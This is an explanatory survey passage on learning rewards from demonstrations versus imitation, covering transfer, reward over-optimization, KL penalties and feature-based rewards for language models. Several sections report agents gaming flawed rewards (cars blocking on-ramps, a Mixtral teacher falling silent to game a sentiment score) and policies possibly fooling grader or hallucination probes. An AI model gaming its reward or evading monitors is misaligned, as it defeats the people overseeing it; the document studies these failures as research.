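| Method | Training environments used | What it carries over | Loss, uniformly diverse | Loss, arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing from the start | several | reward | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, choosing after a warm-up | several | reward | 2.93 | 13.63 |
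| IRL, taking each in turn | several | reward | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | several | reward | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | several | policy | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioral cloning | one | policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | one | reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | one | reward | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a clone in both columns, even though the clone kept its old policy while the researchers computed a new one for each reward with full knowledge of the new environment's dynamics. The learned reward probably did worse because an agent that replans with a partly wrong reward seeks out whatever it wrongly rewards, like the false points on Mill Street.

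In the uniformly diverse sets, the variety of the demonstrations mattered more than the choice between learning a reward and imitating a policy. Using several environments cut IRL's loss to about a sixth, and RIME's loss was a third of the clone's. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, variety alone helped little. IRL that took each environment in turn did only slightly better than the clone, and RIME did worse. Choosing the environments well brought the loss 37% below the clone's. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well.

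The ranking is clearer than whether the differences matter in practice. If the rewards were as large as the researchers allowed, an average action earned about 0.09 points, or roughly 9 points over a 100-step episode. The clone's worst loss of 0.20 is about 2% of that. The search for uniformly diverse sets aimed for an angle of 45°, but the reported average is under 2°, compared with about 33° for the arbitrarily diverse sets. That may be a misprint. If it isn't, the "uniformly diverse" environments were much more alike than their name suggests.

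The researchers also tested the method on sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 cells. When the method chose the mazes from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same loss that taking mazes in turn reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same.

These results all come from small worlds where exact planning is possible, with a simulated expert who behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed. Villin and colleagues show that an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove.

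The study also used one-hot features rather than semantic ones, giving each of the 100 combinations of state and action its own number, so the learned reward could contain any amount of shaping. A short list of features rules out most shaping. If the list is correct, IRL from a single environment might beat the clone, but the study doesn't test that.

### Filling in what the demonstrations leave open

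When the company can't record its courier somewhere else, it has to pick one reward from all those that fit the recordings it has. Lazzati and Metelli derive simple formulas for the centroid, or average, of those rewards. If the expert makes no mistakes, the average reward in each state she visits is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for every other action. If she chooses with some randomness, one formula sets the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it.

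This is the cloned policy in another form, since Swamy and colleagues use the same logarithms to turn a policy into a reward. On a day with A and C open, which she never faced, the estimated reward would be the same for both routes. An agent that plans with such a reward tries to reach situations the expert was in and repeat her actions there. In small grid worlds, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent then behaved much like one that aims to match how often the expert took each action in each place.

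The average is a reasonable choice when nothing else is known, and in the original environment it leads to a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward. But it carries over to new settings little better than a clone does. The courier's two weights predict her choice between A and C only because the company assumed that minutes and pedestrian minutes explain her choices, so the prediction is only as reliable as that assumption.

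A neural network that computes a reward from raw states also has to assign values to places without demonstrations. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods do this badly. These methods train the network to score the demonstrated trips above the alternatives, which it can do by giving high reward to the places the expert visited. In a simple test, four demonstrations led from different directions to a goal at the center of a plane. The learned reward was high along the X that these paths formed and low everywhere else. This can't happen with the courier's features, because a pedestrian minute has the same weight on every street.

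BC-IRL gives the reward a different job:

1. The policy practices briefly with the current reward.
2. The method compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the recorded states.
3. It works out how a change in the reward would have changed the practice, and adjusts the reward so that the policy's actions move closer to the demonstrator's.

During training, the policy reaches states the expert never visited, so the reward has to guide it from those states too. In the simple test, the learned reward rose smoothly toward the goal from all sides.

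When Szot and colleagues trained new agents from different starting points, the average final distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL, 0.36 with exact maximum-entropy IRL and 0.53 with AIRL. These averages come from only three runs, and for the two older methods the reported error was larger than the average. After three times as much training, the AIRL agent also ended close to the goal, at 0.08. So AIRL's reward was highest near the goal, but it gave an agent that started away from the X very little help in getting there.

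A harder test used a simulated robot arm. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 meters. The tests used goals from larger cubes, the largest with about 21 times the volume of the original.

| Side of the test cube | New policy from BC-IRL's reward | New policy from AIRL's reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Cloned policy | Old GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
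| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 35% | 37% |

Even the AIRL reward was far more useful than a cloned policy for moderately distant goals, though it was no better for the most distant ones. The comparison favors the rewards, because policies trained on them were trained in the new settings and the old policies weren't. But the AIRL policies were also trained there, so that training alone can't explain BC-IRL's lead over AIRL.

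Demonstrations can also leave out a kind of behavior that the expert never needs. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) use a version of a classic puzzle, with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. The gold is worth 10 points and meeting the tiger loses 100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door. To a clone that lacks this knowledge, she seems to open each door half the time, and copying her earns −45 points on average. The agent could listen at the doors first, which loses 1 point, and then take the gold for a total of 9. (These figures ignore discounting.)

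An agent that plans with a reward can discover that listening is worthwhile, but the demonstrations don't determine the reward for listening, because the expert never listens. Some IRL methods penalize everything the expert didn't do. Vuorio and colleagues have a person estimate the penalty for exploring, and combine it with the reward inferred from the demonstrations. In this puzzle a rough estimate is enough. If listening always reveals the tiger, it beats guessing as long as the penalty for listening is less than 55 points.

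### Whether the agent can plan in the new place

Results on one benchmark seem to suggest the opposite. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, introduce Labyrinth, in which an agent sees a picture of a maze and must walk from one corner to the opposite one. They used 100 mazes each for training, validation and testing, with no layout repeated. They report that methods without IRL techniques did better. The table shows success rates in mazes of five by five tiles, with the methods grouped as in the paper. BCO and IUPE learn from recordings that contain states but no actions.

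| Method | Group | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | no IRL | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| BCO | no IRL | 70% | 2% | 3% |
| IUPE | no IRL | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| DAgger | IRL | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| GAIL | IRL | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| SQIL | IRL | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Gavenski and Rodrigues think supervised training teaches the network to represent the pictures better. They looked up the training pictures that such a network represented most similarly to a new one, and found that the walls around the agent matched even if the agent stood somewhere else. They believe IRL methods learn such patterns less well because their training signal is less direct.

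The evidence for this ranking is weak. No method solved more than 5 of the 100 test mazes, so the methods differ there by only a few mazes. On the validation mazes, the methods without IRL lead only because of IUPE, whose success rate fell to 5% on the test mazes. Changes to the training mattered far more than the choice of method. Training the clone ten times longer raised its success on the test mazes from 2% to 34%, and a stronger image network raised it to 53%.

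The grouping is also questionable, since DAgger trains a policy on the expert's labels and learns no reward. GAIL and SQIL train with a reward signal, but in the test they ran the finished policy, as the clone did. None of the six methods used a learned reward to plan in a new maze. Gavenski and Rodrigues point out that a standard search algorithm can find a way through any maze, so an agent with a reward for reaching the goal and a correct map of the walls would solve every one. Labyrinth tests the difficult task of reading walls from a picture and acting on them, but it doesn't test whether a reward transfers.

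The paper is more persuasive about older benchmarks, many of which hardly test new settings. In MountainCar, a simple control task, the researchers recorded the actions of one successful episode and replayed them blindly in 100 others. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task. For the Hopper robot, copying the expert's action from the most similar recorded state scored 3,530, against the expert's 3,536. A high score on Hopper in its usual form is therefore weak evidence that an agent can generalize.

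These results are consistent if we separate what the agent's data covered from what the agent could do in the new setting. In the study by Villin and colleagues, the agent with a reward learned from one environment could plan perfectly in every new one and still did worse than a clone, so planning doesn't make up for missing coverage. In Labyrinth, no agent planned with a learned reward, so the supposed advantage of a reward could not appear. Rewards clearly beat clones when the demonstrations, or sound assumptions about the reward, covered what mattered in the new setting and the agent could plan or practice there.

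Evidence from real travelers only partly supports the claim that learned rewards carry over to new settings. Tran and colleagues cite a study of Shanghai taxis in which a learned reward predicted routes to destinations left out of training. But they have found little evidence so far that rewards transfer between road networks, and they note that success with new destinations doesn't prove a reward would work in another city.

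The delivery company can check part of the coverage before it sends the robot to the second town. For each pair of routes there, it calculates the differences in total minutes and in pedestrian minutes. If it has recorded only A-or-B days, it can trust the learned weights only for pairs in which the two differences add up to zero. For any other pair, it needs some B-or-C days as well. The company can't learn from this calculation that the second town's pedestrian streets are smooth, so someone has to look at them or record the courier there.

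## What happens when a learned reward is pursued hard

In situations like those in the demonstrations, a cloned policy does roughly what the demonstrator did, including any bad habits. A planner with a learned reward instead searches for the plan that scores highest, so it may pick a plan just because the reward overrates it, even one that no demonstrator ever tried.

### A reward that fits every recorded trip

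Suppose the company also wants its robot to learn how fast to ride. The courier cycles at 12, 16 or 20 km/h, each on a third of her trips. Up to 20 km/h, a trip's true score equals its speed in km/h. Above 20, parcels start to break, and each extra km/h lowers the true score by 3 points. From her trips, the company learns a reward of 1 point per km/h, which equals the true score at every speed she used.

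| Speed | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 12 | 12 |
| 16 km/h | 16 | 16 |
| 20 km/h | 20 | 20 |
| 25 km/h | 25 | 5 |
| 40 km/h | 40 | −40 |

A clone averages 16 points. A planner that can choose only among the courier's own speeds does better, since it always rides at 20 km/h. But with the same reward, more capable robots do worse. One with a top speed of 25 km/h rides at 25 and scores 5, and one that can reach 40 scores −40.

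Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that maximizing an arbitrary reward would usually end in disaster and that people can convey only a limited amount of information about what they want. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a reward based only on outcomes does worse than a policy chosen with no knowledge. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives good results, as a top speed of 20 km/h does here.

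The same thing happens in less artificial settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The real aim was to keep total commuting time short, but the reward was average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score fell from about −2,300 under ordinary driving to about −57,000.

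Semantic features do not prevent this kind of failure, since average speed is itself a feature that anyone can name and check, but they do make it easier to find before the agent acts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents with hand-written rewards. In 13 of them, the reward included points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues could often construct a counterexample just by reading the reward. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver, whether the penalty is hand-written or learned.

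### Why a low training error is not enough

Testing the learned reward on more recorded trips may not reveal an error that changes what the planner does. Suppose one recorded trip in a million was at 40 km/h, and the reward is 80 points too high at that speed and correct on all the other trips. Its average error is 0.00008 points, so it would pass almost any such test, but the planner would still ride at 40 km/h every time.

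Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a small average error on the data and still make a bad policy optimal. They measure a policy's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose the learned reward's average error must stay within some limit, however small, expressed as a fraction of the true reward's range. If the states and actions used by a high-regret policy make up a smaller share of the data than that fraction, some reward function meets the limit and still makes that policy optimal.

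The proof uses a reward that is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's states and actions, which it gives the highest score in the range. The bad policy gets the top score at every step, so no other policy can beat it. Each error is at most the full range, and the errors affect only a tiny share of the data, so the average error stays below the standard.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data include every state and action at least occasionally. The threshold depends on how rare the rarest cases are. In the example, the planner prefers 40 km/h to 20 only if the learned reward overrates 40 by at least 60 points more than it overrates 20. With one such trip in a million, an average error below 0.00006 points would rule that out. A company could not check its reward that precisely with an ordinary sample of trips.

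The negative result shows that a misleading reward exists, but not that training will find it. A short list of features excludes many of the rewards in the proof, because a reward with a single weight on speed cannot overrate only 40 km/h. In the example, though, the weight that fits the slow trips still overrates the fast ones.

The distance between the policy and the data also limits the damage. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bound the error in a policy's average learned reward by

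C × (root-mean-square error on the training data),

where C measures how far the policy's behavior departs from those data. It equals 1 if they match exactly. For the robot that always rides at 40, C is 1,000 and the root-mean-square error is 0.08, so the bound is 80 points, which is exactly how wrong the learned reward is. If the robot rode at 40 on only one trip in 1,000 and otherwise copied the courier, C would be about 1.4 and the bound about 0.11 points. But if the data contained no trip at 40 at all, C would be infinite for both robots, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

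### How the true score rises and then falls

The early measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model pursues a learned reward harder. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels.

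The learned reward was pursued with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the learned score kept improving. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the new policy had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce its own answers, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

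gain = d(a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons reached higher peaks, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much the amount of data helps.

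Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive such a rule. They model answers as having normally distributed true scores with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

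Only the smaller of the two terms matters, so moving further from the original policy doesn't help once K exceeds log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train any policies.

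In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing, using language models that compared two stories as the reward models. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points but fell to 501 by the end of training. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended higher, at 542.

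These results show again that accuracy on fixed data is a poor way to choose a reward for training. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain, because they were also trained with different methods and the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of them, which is close to chance. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line, a repetition that readers would probably detect sooner than the gold judge.

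A developer can also update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training and gives more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble what the policy now writes. This significantly improved results on summarization and chat. The method still relies on the old comparisons, so it can't help much with behavior they don't contain.

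### What imitation gives up

A clone's training has no term that favors extreme speeds, so the clone avoids this failure, but it also gives up the benefit of searching. In the bicycle example, the clone averages 16 points, although 20 are available from speeds the courier already uses. The guarantee by Foster and colleagues has the same limit, since it only bounds how much worse than the expert a clone will be.

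A clone that always takes the demonstrator's most probable action can do slightly better than she does, because it leaves out random mistakes such as the courier's occasional wrong turns. But it can't find a better route that she never considered. Marklund and colleagues give the example of curing cancer. A designer could reward an AI system for doing this without knowing how, but nobody can demonstrate it.

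Imitation isn't automatically safe either, because a clone's small errors can compound. Developers therefore often combine the two approaches.

### Cloning first, then optimizing with a penalty

The usual combination for language models starts with a policy π₀ cloned from demonstrations. The developer then learns a reward r, often from people's comparisons of the clone's answers. Finally, the developer trains a new policy π, starting from the clone, to maximize

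average of r under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the penalty. It charges β points for each nat by which π departs from the clone. Something that the clone does one time in a million costs log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats if the new policy does it every time, and something the clone never does costs infinitely much. If the training finds the best policy, the probability of each action a in a one-step task is proportional to

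π₀(a) × e^(r(a) / β).

The reward therefore adjusts the clone's probabilities and doesn't replace them. Suppose the clone rides at 12, 16 or 20 km/h with equal probability and at 40 km/h one time in a million. The formula then gives the following results:

| Policy | Trips at 40 km/h | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.0001% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| β = 5 | 0.01% | 17.9 | 17.9 |
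| β = 3 | 0.2% | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| β = 2 | 5% | 20.5 | 16.2 |
| β = 1 | 99.9% | 40.0 | −40.0 |

With a moderate penalty, the robot rides at 20 more often and beats the courier. As the penalty weakens, the learned score keeps rising while the true score falls sharply. A developer who saw only the learned scores would pick the row with the worst true score.

Experiments have given different results on how much the penalty helps. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. The gold score at a given distance from the original policy was no better with the penalty than without it. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with one of their verdict-only judges, and the weakest gave the best stories by the gold judge's ratings. Scores peaked above 1,100 points with the weakest penalty and below 400 with the strongest. Training may have stopped before over-optimization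 set in, so the test doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe in longer runs.

Whether the penalty works also depends on how the learned reward's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare enough, loosening the penalty can make the policy arbitrarily good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous learned reward but are no more useful than the original policy. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

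Laidlaw and colleagues argue against the usual penalty, which compares the new policy's actions with the original policy's at each step. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the original, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They instead penalize differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which gives a much larger penalty for behavior that is rare under the original policy. For this penalty, they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves, provided the learned reward correlates with the true one under the original policy.

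The table shows the true reward in three of their simulations.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

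Without a penalty, the policy did far worse than the original in all three cases. The ordinary penalty prevented this but clearly improved on the original policy only in traffic. The new penalty helped in all three. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be hard to find without knowing the true reward. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the penalties on actions and on visited states are the same, and χ² did only slightly better than KL.

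### When the imitator is not the demonstrator

The penalty keeps the new policy close to the clone, which only approximates the demonstrator the developer trusts. Suppose the courier would never ride at 40 km/h. A network trained on her trips may still give that speed a probability of one in a million, because the trips don't prove she would never ride that fast. A robot that rides at 40 km/h is then 13.8 nats from the clone but infinitely far from the courier.

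Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap becomes a serious problem when the agent is very capable. They analyze an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights as it sees more data.

For each hypothesis about the courier, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behavior until some new event, such as the first snowfall in June, and reward-maximizing behavior afterward. Both fit every recording made before that event equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator has to give the second hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that switches to maximizing reward after the snowfall therefore diverges from the imitator by about 14 nats in total. Cohen and colleagues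 prove that the total divergence from such a switch has a fixed limit that depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, however long the agent continues and however safe the demonstrator is. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and running out of such events takes an extremely long time.

One experiment tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could depart from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, the student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5.

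Most of the departure from the original model came at the start, because the original model also predicts more silence once a conversation contains several silences. Another language model rated the original teacher's conversations better than the 10-nat version's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat version's in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, even though the average departure per word was smaller. A model's behavior can therefore change completely while its average departure per word stays low.

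Cohen and colleagues estimate that far fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would respond this way, so the agent was much further from people than from the model of people. The experiment shows that a strict limit on the distance from an imitator can permit behavior that the people it imitates would hardly ever show. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not the idealized imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

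They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it and asks for help the rest of the time. If one hypothesis gives the courier a 90% chance of turning left and another gives 70%, the imitator turns left with probability 70%, turns right with probability 10% and asks a person the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Fluri and colleagues prove that low training error doesn't guarantee low regret, even with the kinds of penalty that developers use for language models.

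### Named features in current systems

Developers of language models have also returned to rewards that are weighted sums of named features. The features now describe text, and another language model usually measures them.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI researchers break the desired behavior into statements that are either true or false of an answer. Examples are that the answer says the model can't comply, or that it criticizes the user in judgmental language. Rules then rank the possible combinations as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

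score from an ordinary reward model + Σ (weight × probability that the statement is true).

The researchers fit the weights so that the total agrees with the rules' ranking. If "judgmental" had a weight of −2 and the grader were 90% sure it applied, the answer would lose 1.8 points. The trained model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback.

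The weights are easy to read and change, but the grader is a neural network. Training rewards whatever raises the grader's estimates, so a policy could learn phrasing that the grader wrongly classifies as polite. The researchers found that the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions mattered a lot.

Later systems use much longer lists, called rubrics. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a rubric of 329 behaviors. A language model scores candidate answers on these behaviors and ranks the answers, and the researchers fit the weights that best reproduce the ranking. For two of three models, the resulting reward agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the third, GPT-OSS. The model to be trained also did the scoring and ranking, so the weights reflect its own preferences until a developer changes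 them. Many of the 329 behaviors rarely or never occurred in the experiments, so the data provided little information about their weights, which is risky if training later makes those behaviors common.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, take the features from inside the model. Their aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Verifying each claim with a web search is expensive, but the model's internal activity often indicates how reliable a claim is. The method has four steps:

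1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses web search to check claims written by a smaller model, Gemma.
2. Small networks called probes learn to predict the results from Gemma's internal activity.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction solves the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma on that estimate, multiplied by scores for being readable and on topic.

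The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but the trained policy without any monitoring accounted for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, because Gemma wrote more carefully after a correction. The remaining 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. The same monitoring reduced hallucinations by about 31% when applied to the original Gemma. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

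Gemma could over-optimize the reward by learning to write text that fools the probes. To make this harder, the researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training, so the policy could influence them only through its text. They found little sign that the policy had learned to fool them. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, and Gemini preferred its answers 51% of the time. The researchers caution that longer training could change this. Gemini supplied the training labels and the final evaluation, so its mistakes would not show up in the results.

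Driving systems use similar combinations. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a planner that learned from expert drivers to score a fixed set of candidate paths. The method runs the planner in simulation and looks for situations connected with its mistakes. If the candidates still include a safe alternative, the planner learns to score that path higher. It also keeps training on earlier corrections so that it doesn't forget them. After a few rounds, a planner of moderate quality matched or beat the best existing ones on nuPlan, a set of driving benchmarks, with the clearest gains in rare and difficult situations.

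This resembles DAgger, except that the search over candidate paths replaces the expert. Gong and colleagues chose it over reinforcement learning because driving rewards are sparse and combine many aims, which makes trial and error inefficient or unstable. The fixed set of paths also limits how much the planner can exploit an error in its scores, much as a top speed of 20 km/h protects the courier's parcels. But if every path in the set is bad, the planner has no good path to learn from, so the method skips those situations.
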